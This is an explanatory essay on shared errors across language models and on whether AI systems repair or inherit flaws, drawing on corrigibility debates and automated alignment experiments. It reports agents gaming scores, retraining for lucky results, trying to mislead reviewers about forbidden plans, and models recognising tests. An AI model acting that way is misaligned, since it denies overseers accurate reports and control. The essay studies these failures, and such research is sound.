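A group of models can share more mistakes than comparisons of pairs would suggest. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models from 21 providers on mathematics problems and found that every model failed on the same 5.2% of problems. A statistical model based on how often each pair failed together predicted 2.3%. But the 5.2% figure comes from just 17 problems, and an error in the answer key would also make every model appear wrong.

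The evidence from 2026 also casts doubt on the idea that a checker from another model family is necessarily better. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, studied how often pairs of models accept the same false claim. Their formula resembles Eckhardt and Lee's:

P(both accept) = p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares of false claims that each model accepts, and ρ is the correlation between their errors. The study covered 15 models from five families and used simple classifiers to read each model's verdict from its activations. With one type of classifier, the average correlation was 0.36 for pairs from the same family and 0.26 for pairs from different families, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, that share was slightly higher for pairs from different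 families.

Accuracy can matter more than independence. For example, suppose a model accepts 10% of false claims and developers want a second model to check it.

| Checker | False claims the checker accepts | Correlation | Share of the first model's mistakes exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully independent | 10% | 0 | 90% |
| Different family | 10% | 0.26 | 67% |
| Same family | 10% | 0.36 | 58% |
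| Same family, more accurate | 5% | 0.36 | 71% |

The more accurate checker from the same family exposes slightly more mistakes than the less accurate one from a different family. However, these studies all measured factual and reasoning mistakes. A tendency to deceive might be much more specific to one lineage than these mistakes are, in which case an unrelated checker could be more useful than these results imply.

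### Programs written by AI agents

N-version programming was expensive because it meant paying several teams to write the same program. AI agents have made extra versions cheap, so researchers have been able to repeat Knight and Leveson's classic experiment. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave the original specification to agents running 23 different models and asked for programs in three programming languages. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200 initial tests and went on to the million-test stage.

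More than half of these 48 programs never failed. But two or more failed together on 429 tests, when about 115 would be expected if they failed independently. Many made the same mistake when checking whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. They used the circle that passes through all three points, which is enormous if the points are almost in a line, even though a much smaller circle would contain them. Using different programming languages did not prevent shared failures. Among 146 pairs of faulty programs in different languages, 81 failed on exactly the same tests.

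The researchers also formed every possible group of three programs and let each group vote. The average number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group. Much of this drop came from one very poor program, which had caused more than half of all the single-program failures and which the other two members of a group could usually outvote. The worst groups still failed on 419 tests. Voting therefore removed mistakes that only one program made but did little about mistakes that programs shared.

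Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, found a similar limit across 224 programming problems and twelve models. Voting among five programs raised the share of fully correct solutions from 88% to 91%, only 44% of the gain that independent failures would have allowed. When the same model wrote all five programs, voting achieved 24% of the possible gain. Using different models helped much more than changing the programming language or the wording of the request. The programs also failed together more often on unusual inputs, such as the largest allowed values, which ordinary use is least likely to test.

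In this study, the stronger models' failures were less like those of other models, the opposite of what the research on multiple-choice questions found. This may be because weak programmers of any kind make the same simple mistakes, while a multiple-choice question offers every model the same plausible wrong answer. It is unclear which result is the better guide to mistakes in training code. Writing training code is more like solving these programming problems than answering multiple-choice questions, but it often lacks the problems' clear specifications and tests.

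### Where shared mistakes come from

Companies collect much of their pretraining text from the same web, so a false claim common there can reach all of their models. The web also contains a growing amount of AI output. If a company trains its model directly on a rival's answers, the two lineages become connected, and outsiders may never find out. Kim and colleagues found that one Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer to 99.87% of the questions both got wrong. The researchers knew of no publicly stated relationship between the two.

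Separate lineages can also get the same flaw from shared software. A company that used a popular training library before October 2024 could have had the gradient-accumulation bug even if it wrote all its other code itself.

Shared methods may be the hardest source of common flaws to notice, because each company can apply the same bad advice in separate code. For example, the developers of GPT-3, Jurassic-1, Gopher and Megatron-Turing NLG all used too little training text, so anyone who compared those models in 2021 would have seen four teams agree. The mistake became clear only when researchers at DeepMind, which had made Gopher, tested the advice. In this case, trying a different method was more useful than having different developers.

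Even if companies shared nothing, Eckhardt and Lee's result implies that they would still tend to fail on the same hard problems.

### What a rebuild from scratch would need

A full rebuild would have to block every route by which flaws pass from one model to the next. Developers would start with new random weights, so that no flaws carried over from the old ones. They would need training text written by people, mostly from before late 2022, when AI-generated text became common. People would have to write the training code from a description of what it should do, because anyone who consulted the old files could copy their mistakes. People, or programs that check against known answers, would have to grade the model's outputs. People who had not seen the company's existing tests would have to write new ones.

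The computing cost might be acceptable. A company that made four generations a year and rebuilt one model every two years would need one additional large run for every eight ordinary ones. The labour would probably cost more. Kwa's central guess was that AI multiplies research output by 2.5, so people working without it might need two and a half years to do what now takes one. The rebuilt model would probably be less capable than the company's newest model, and it would know little about recent events.

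A smaller rebuild would be cheaper but could miss flaws that appear only at full size. For example, the drifting copies in BLOOM arose in software that splits a large model among many chips, and a model that fits on one chip would not use that software. Small models also gave misleading results in the original research on how much training text to use.

The results would be hard to interpret as well. A rebuilt model would differ from the existing one in thousands of ways. Some differences would reveal flaws in the old model or the new one, but most would just come from different training text or a different random initialization. Developers would have to investigate many differences to find the few that revealed flaws.

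For the same reason, the rebuilt model would be more useful as a comparison than as a replacement. Old code contains solutions to problems that people may have forgotten, such as the workaround that Anthropic's engineers removed too soon. A team starting from scratch would lack these solutions and would introduce new mistakes.

### Cheaper comparisons

Developers can get some of the same benefit by returning to an older *checkpoint*, a saved copy of a model's weights. They could train two copies from it, leaving a suspected source of trouble out of one. OpenAI could have used this method to test whether GPT-5.5 inherited its tendency to mention goblins, by fine-tuning one copy on the examples that mentioned them and another on the remaining examples. Because the two copies share everything else, a clear difference between them is much easier to explain than a difference between a company's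 model and a complete rebuild. However, developers must already suspect a particular source, and both copies keep any flaw that was in the checkpoint.

Comparing models from rival companies can reveal flaws that nobody thought to look for. A program could count how often each model uses every word in answers to the same questions and list the largest differences. "Goblin" would probably have been near the top of such a list well before GPT-5.5. Disagreement can reveal a mistake even when all the models are wrong. On HELM, when two models both got a question wrong, their answers differed 40% of the time.

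Mistakes are harder to spot when models agree, but Gorbett and colleagues found a way to expose some shared ones without knowing the right answers. They asked models to judge opposite claims separately, for example that one number is smaller than another and that it is larger. If two models accept both claims, they must share at least one mistake. The method can't detect consistent mistakes, such as accepting the false claim and rejecting the true one.

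These approaches would probably expose different flaws:

| Flaw | Training again from an older checkpoint | Comparing with a rival's model | Rebuilding from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Habit recently learned from an earlier model | Yes, if the checkpoint is old enough | Often | Yes |
| Bug in the company's own training code | Only if the developers also change the code | Sometimes | Often |
| Bug in a public training library | Only if the developers stop using the library | Only if the rival doesn't use it | Only if the new team avoids it |
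| Bad advice that the whole field follows | No | No | Only if the new team questions it |
| False claim that is common on the web | No | Sometimes | No |

When a comparison finds that models disagree, someone still has to determine which one is right, and a majority vote can pick the wrong answer. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models. At least one of them answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3%, less than the best single model's 90.5%. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A developer who trusted the majority would therefore have rejected a correct answer on about 14% of the questions.

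## Would an AI system repair the flaws it inherits, or pass them on?

When two models disagree, someone has to find and fix the mistake. AI companies increasingly give this kind of work to the models themselves. Researchers disagree about whether each model will improve on its predecessors or overlook the flaws it shares with them.

### Why a cooperative system might correct itself

The best-known argument that an AI system would repair the flaws it inherits is in *Corrigibility* (2017), by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. He calls an AI system *corrigible* if, among other things, it helps people find out whether they built the right system, correct their mistakes, stay informed about its behaviour and remain in control.

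Christiano argues that an AI system with its own goals will generally prefer a successor that shares them. If those goals are a distorted version of what its developers wanted, the distortion will persist, and the next system may add to it. A corrigible system would prefer a successor that shares its developers' preferences. It may know those preferences only roughly, but it can tell that the developers would want it to know them better, so it helps to correct the error. Christiano concludes that developers only need to get close enough for the systems to help correct the remaining errors. He compares a series of such systems to someone walking along the bottom of a ravine, rather than on a balance beam where they could fall at any moment.

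Suppose we could measure how far a system's goals are from its developers' intentions. Each generation adds one unit of error, and a corrigible system helps remove a fifth of the existing error, so the error settles at five units. Suppose also that a system more than ten units away stops helping. Ordinary generations never get that far, but one bad training run that added six extra units would take the lineage from five to eleven. The error would then grow by one unit per generation, because the systems would no longer help remove it.

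Christiano accepts that some small changes could knock a lineage off course like this, and he calls his picture a simplification. He also warns against relying on a system that cooperates only because it shares its developers' long-term goals. If its goals differed even slightly from theirs, it could become their adversary.

If he is right, each generation helps to repair flaws faster than new ones are created, as the growth model requires. But his argument is mainly about what a system is trying to do. A fully cooperative model could still reuse the script that compares only the first lines of documents because it hadn't noticed the flaw.

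### Objections and Christiano's replies

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), thought developers shouldn't rely on corrigibility unless it was simple enough for them to define and check. Otherwise, he argued, a system might seem corrigible while it was less capable than people, then behave in extreme ways once it was smart enough to reconsider the principle. Christiano replied that corrigibility would be part of how the system reasoned, not a principle for it to reconsider. He granted that a system that had learned corrigibility could still fail on inputs unlike those in its training.

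MIRI's *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal* contains a 2018 exchange about a plan in which many copies of a model work together as a more capable team, developers train a new model to imitate the team, and the process repeats. Yudkowsky pointed out that a team of well-meaning members can still do harm. If each member carries out a few steps of a huge calculation that nobody understands, their good intentions don't influence its purpose. Christiano agreed and said his aim was to combine the copies in a way that never introduced harmful goals.

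Yudkowsky also described a program that solves a Rubik's Cube and secretly makes the computer's memory send out mobile phone signals. Running the program shows that it solves the puzzle, but not that it does nothing else. A model that builds its successor has the same problem, since confirming that new code does its job is much easier than ruling out every side effect.

Christiano answered that a smarter system with access to the weaker system's internal workings could look for side effects, and that developers could search for situations in which a system was especially likely to behave badly. He considered both problems hard and wrote that he would be "largely convinced that I'm doomed" if either proved impossible. In his plan, the team of copies is the smarter system that does the checking, whereas a company that uses last year's model to check this year's has a checker weaker than the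 model being checked.

Another critic, Armstrong (2018), questioned in *The limits of corrigibility* whether the idea was clear enough to use. He objected that nobody knew how to ensure that an AI system's answers were even accurate or informative. Christiano replied that the idea had "definitely not been pinned down yet" and that he knew of no training method that would reliably produce corrigibility.

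The objection most relevant to hidden flaws comes from a 2025 essay, *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss*, whose author accepts that every repair improves the odds but expects progress to stall once the visible problems are gone. The essay compares AI developers to a shipbuilder who can test ships only on a lake. The builder will soon fix the leaks, but can predict what a storm would do to the ship after ten years at sea only from an understanding of waves, rust and metal. Similarly, developers can test a system only before it has run large research projects and redesigned parts of itself. A corrigible system would be willing to help them predict what happens later, but it would mostly be guessing, as they are.

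One reader asked why the system couldn't report a problem as it began to appear. The author agreed that this might sometimes work, but thought many of the changes would be too fast or too messy for even the system to catch.

### What AI systems have repaired so far

AI systems have been good at repairing problems that produce a clear symptom or score. For example, Anthropic estimates that Claude's automated code review would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai. The company's engineers had missed all of those bugs.

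If the reviewer also caught a third of the flaws that never cause an incident, the number of flaws in the lineage would eventually settle a third lower. But Anthropic says its engineers wrote the code behind the one-third estimate, so it doesn't measure how well Claude notices its own mistakes.

Claude has also repaired old problems. In April 2026, it made more than 800 fixes that reduced one class of errors by a factor of a thousand in Anthropic's API, which other companies' software uses to reach Claude. The engineer who supervised the work estimated that it would have taken a person four years. Both this problem and the goblins could be detected. The API errors could be counted, and people had noticed the word "goblin" before Codex traced it to a faulty reward.

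The most striking result is from an alignment problem. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes an experiment on how a weak model can train a stronger one, which is a stand-in for people supervising systems smarter than themselves. The score was the share of a performance gap that a method recovered:

(strong model's score − weak teacher's score) / (best possible score − weak teacher's score)

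If the weak teacher scores 60% and the strong model could reach 80% with correct training answers, a method that gets it to 70% has recovered half of the gap. Two researchers spent seven days refining four methods from earlier work and recovered 23% of the gap. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked for five more days, sharing their results, and recovered 97%. The copies used about 800 hours of combined work and $18,000.

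The success only partly carried over to other settings. The best method recovered 94% of the gap on mathematics problems and 47% on coding. The second-best recovered 75% on mathematics but made coding worse. When the researchers tried the best method on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system, it produced no statistically significant improvement. They tested only one idea there, with a simple scoring method, so better results may be possible. But Anthropic found that the agents tend to exploit peculiarities of the models and data they are given.

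Some of the agents also cheated. One noticed that the most common answer to a mathematics problem was usually right, so it told the strong model to choose that answer and ignored the weak teacher. The researchers caught and disqualified such entries. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, concludes that automating this kind of research is already practical. However, the research problem was unusually suitable because it had a single objective score.

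### Can a model repair its successor?

A later project addressed the question of inheritance more directly. Chen, Wen and Kirchner, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (2026), had agents running Claude Opus 4.8 try to fix ten known problems in small models, including deception, flattery and revealing private information. For each problem, the agents proposed training methods and tried to raise the model's scores on several benchmarks. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger.

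When the agents had only one benchmark to improve, the resulting method did not generalize. An automated repair may therefore fix little more than what the tests cover.

The researchers then had Claude Sonnet 5 work on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model that had not yet gone through most of its alignment training. Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours. Anthropic reports that the best one closed 65% of the gap between the early version's alignment score and a perfect score. The released Opus 4.8, which had gone through the company's full alignment training, closed 72% of that gap. So a model can correct many known faults in a stronger one, at least when the difference in ability is small. The researchers did not test whether the improvement would last through extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks.

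In the main experiments, repairing the small models made them worse at following precise instructions in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 percentage points in five of them. All ten repairs still passed the check for lost abilities, because the test was too small for a repair to fail unless the score fell by roughly 11 to 13 points. A company that recorded only whether each repair passed would not have known about the decline.

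### When the author and the reviewer share a blind spot

A flaw is especially likely to survive if it impairs a model's ability to recognise it. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, give the example of an AI system that writes a test for hidden goals and names the file "scheming_test.py". A model that sees the name can guess that it is being tested. If a related model reviews the test and also misses the problem, the test will go into use, and later models may pass because they recognise that it is a test.

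Jacob Pfau, one of the paper's authors, had made the underlying argument in an online comment. He wrote that human science is trustworthy because separate groups make different mistakes and criticise one another, not because individual scientists have especially good judgment. If a few closely related models do most of the research, an entire field could make the same mistake. Models from different companies already give many of the same wrong answers, so adding a second company's model would help only partly.

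Pfau also doubts that people could check just the risky parts of the work. Even an agent that is only writing code makes dozens of small judgments, such as which results to plot and which oddities to mention, and nobody has time to check them all. He expects these judgments to get less reliable as models move beyond what people can do, because developers will have fewer human examples to use for training.

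Training on human approval can make the remaining mistakes harder to find. Suppose a model makes 100 obvious mistakes, of which reviewers catch 90%, and 100 subtle ones, of which they catch 10%. Suppose training then eliminates every kind of mistake they caught, leaving 10 obvious mistakes and 90 subtle ones. At the same rates, reviewers would catch only 18 of these 100. The model would make half as many mistakes, but the number that nobody catches would fall only from 100 to 82. Redwood Research had a similar worry after Anthropic's scoring error, that models that learn to do well on whatever is checked in training will tend to miss the rest.

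A flaw in a measure can spread further than a flaw in a result. Bowkis and colleagues expect that AI systems will eventually invent their own measures of alignment. If such a measure has a hidden flaw, every later study that uses it to choose between methods will inherit that flaw.

Sound studies can still lead to the wrong conclusion if they all depend on the same assumption. Suppose a company starts with a 20% estimate that its next model has dangerous hidden goals, and ten studies each halve the odds. If the studies are independent, the estimate falls to about 0.02%. But suppose all ten rely on the same theory of how models behave, and there is a 10% chance that the theory is wrong, in which case the studies provide no evidence. The estimate should then be about 2%, more than 80 times higher.

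Researchers in other fields often discover such errors when a later experiment fails. Discovering them this way is much riskier in alignment, because a company might learn that its safety assessment was wrong only after it had released a dangerous system. *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, a note by a member of the UK AI Security Institute's alignment team, gives this lack of safe feedback as a reason AI might speed up alignment research less than other AI research. Chen and colleagues have a similar concern. Their agents could try hundreds of ideas because each took about half an hour to train, but some failures may appear only when a model works on its own for days.

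A model can pass on flaws without hiding anything on purpose, but developers' risk reports also consider whether a misaligned model might deliberately pass its goals to a successor.

The argument about blind spots is plausible, but neither Pfau nor Bowkis and colleagues measured how often a model misses the flaws it inherited. The repair experiments provide some indirect evidence. Claude Opus 4.8 did the research, approved the code and later searched the records for cheating. It confirmed cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of these, a copy of the model had retrained the same model hoping for a lucky score, while in eight it had tried to mislead the reviewer about a forbidden plan. A model can therefore recognise at least some misconduct by copies of itself, especially when they write openly about it in their reasoning. However, the count would exclude any behaviour that Opus 4.8 didn't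 regard as cheating.

The agents also used the same basic technique, training the model on its own non-flattering answers, in 98% of their attempts to reduce flattery. The technique came from the research literature and worked well on the tests. But if it doesn't reduce some kind of flattery, nearly all of the attempts would have left that kind in place.

### What would tell the two views apart

Both views predict that the next few generations will do better on tests for known flaws. They differ mainly about flaws that nobody is measuring, and the difference could stay small for years.

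If a lineage of AI systems gained ten flaws per generation and each system removed 90% of the flaws it inherited, the total would settle at about 11. But if one of the ten new flaws in each generation fell in a blind spot and the systems never removed it, the total would reach about 15 after five generations and about 60 after 50. Developers would still see only the ten or so flaws outside the blind spot.

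| What developers could observe | If AI repairs most inherited flaws | If inherited blind spots protect many flaws |
|---|---|---|
| Scores on tests for known flaws | Improve | Improve |
| Flaws found by a new kind of test | Mostly recent | Often several generations old |
| A model's success at finding its predecessor's mistakes | Similar to that of an equally skilled outside model | Clearly lower |
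| A repaired tendency after further training | Usually stays away | More often returns, perhaps in another form |

Developers could estimate the fraction of flaws removed each generation by running a new test and checking how old the flaws it finds are. In a lineage whose total number of flaws has levelled off, the share that are at least four generations old is (1 − d)^4, where d is the fraction removed each generation. That is about 6% if d is 50% and 66% if d is 10%. The test has to be new because developers have already removed many of the flaws that their existing tests can find. They would also need to keep old models and code to work out when each flaw first appeared.

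Developers could get a faster answer by planting a flaw. They could take two copies of a model, train one to write code that skips files it can't read, and have both review the same programs, half of which contain that shortcut. If the altered copy found the shortcut as often as the other copy, the habit would not have made it worse at noticing the flaw. If it found the shortcut less often but caught other bugs equally well, that would be direct evidence that a model's flaw as an author can weaken it as a reviewer. Developers could then train a successor on the altered copy's output and repeat the test.

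Bowkis and colleagues suggest related experiments for research that is hard to check. In one, a team uses AI to hide errors in research papers while another team uses AI to look for them. In another, an AI system works on a problem that scientists solved after its training data ends, and people compare its conclusions with the known answer. Such experiments would be most useful for studying inherited flaws if some of the AI reviewers shared a lineage with the AI author and others did not.

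Further training would test whether a repair had removed a tendency or only its visible signs. Developers could give the version of Opus 4.8 that Sonnet 5 repaired ordinary reinforcement learning, then examine it with tests that neither model helped write. If the old problems returned, the 65% improvement would have been partly superficial. If they did not return in either this model or its successor, Christiano's ravine would look more realistic, though only for the ten problems that Sonnet 5 was already looking for.
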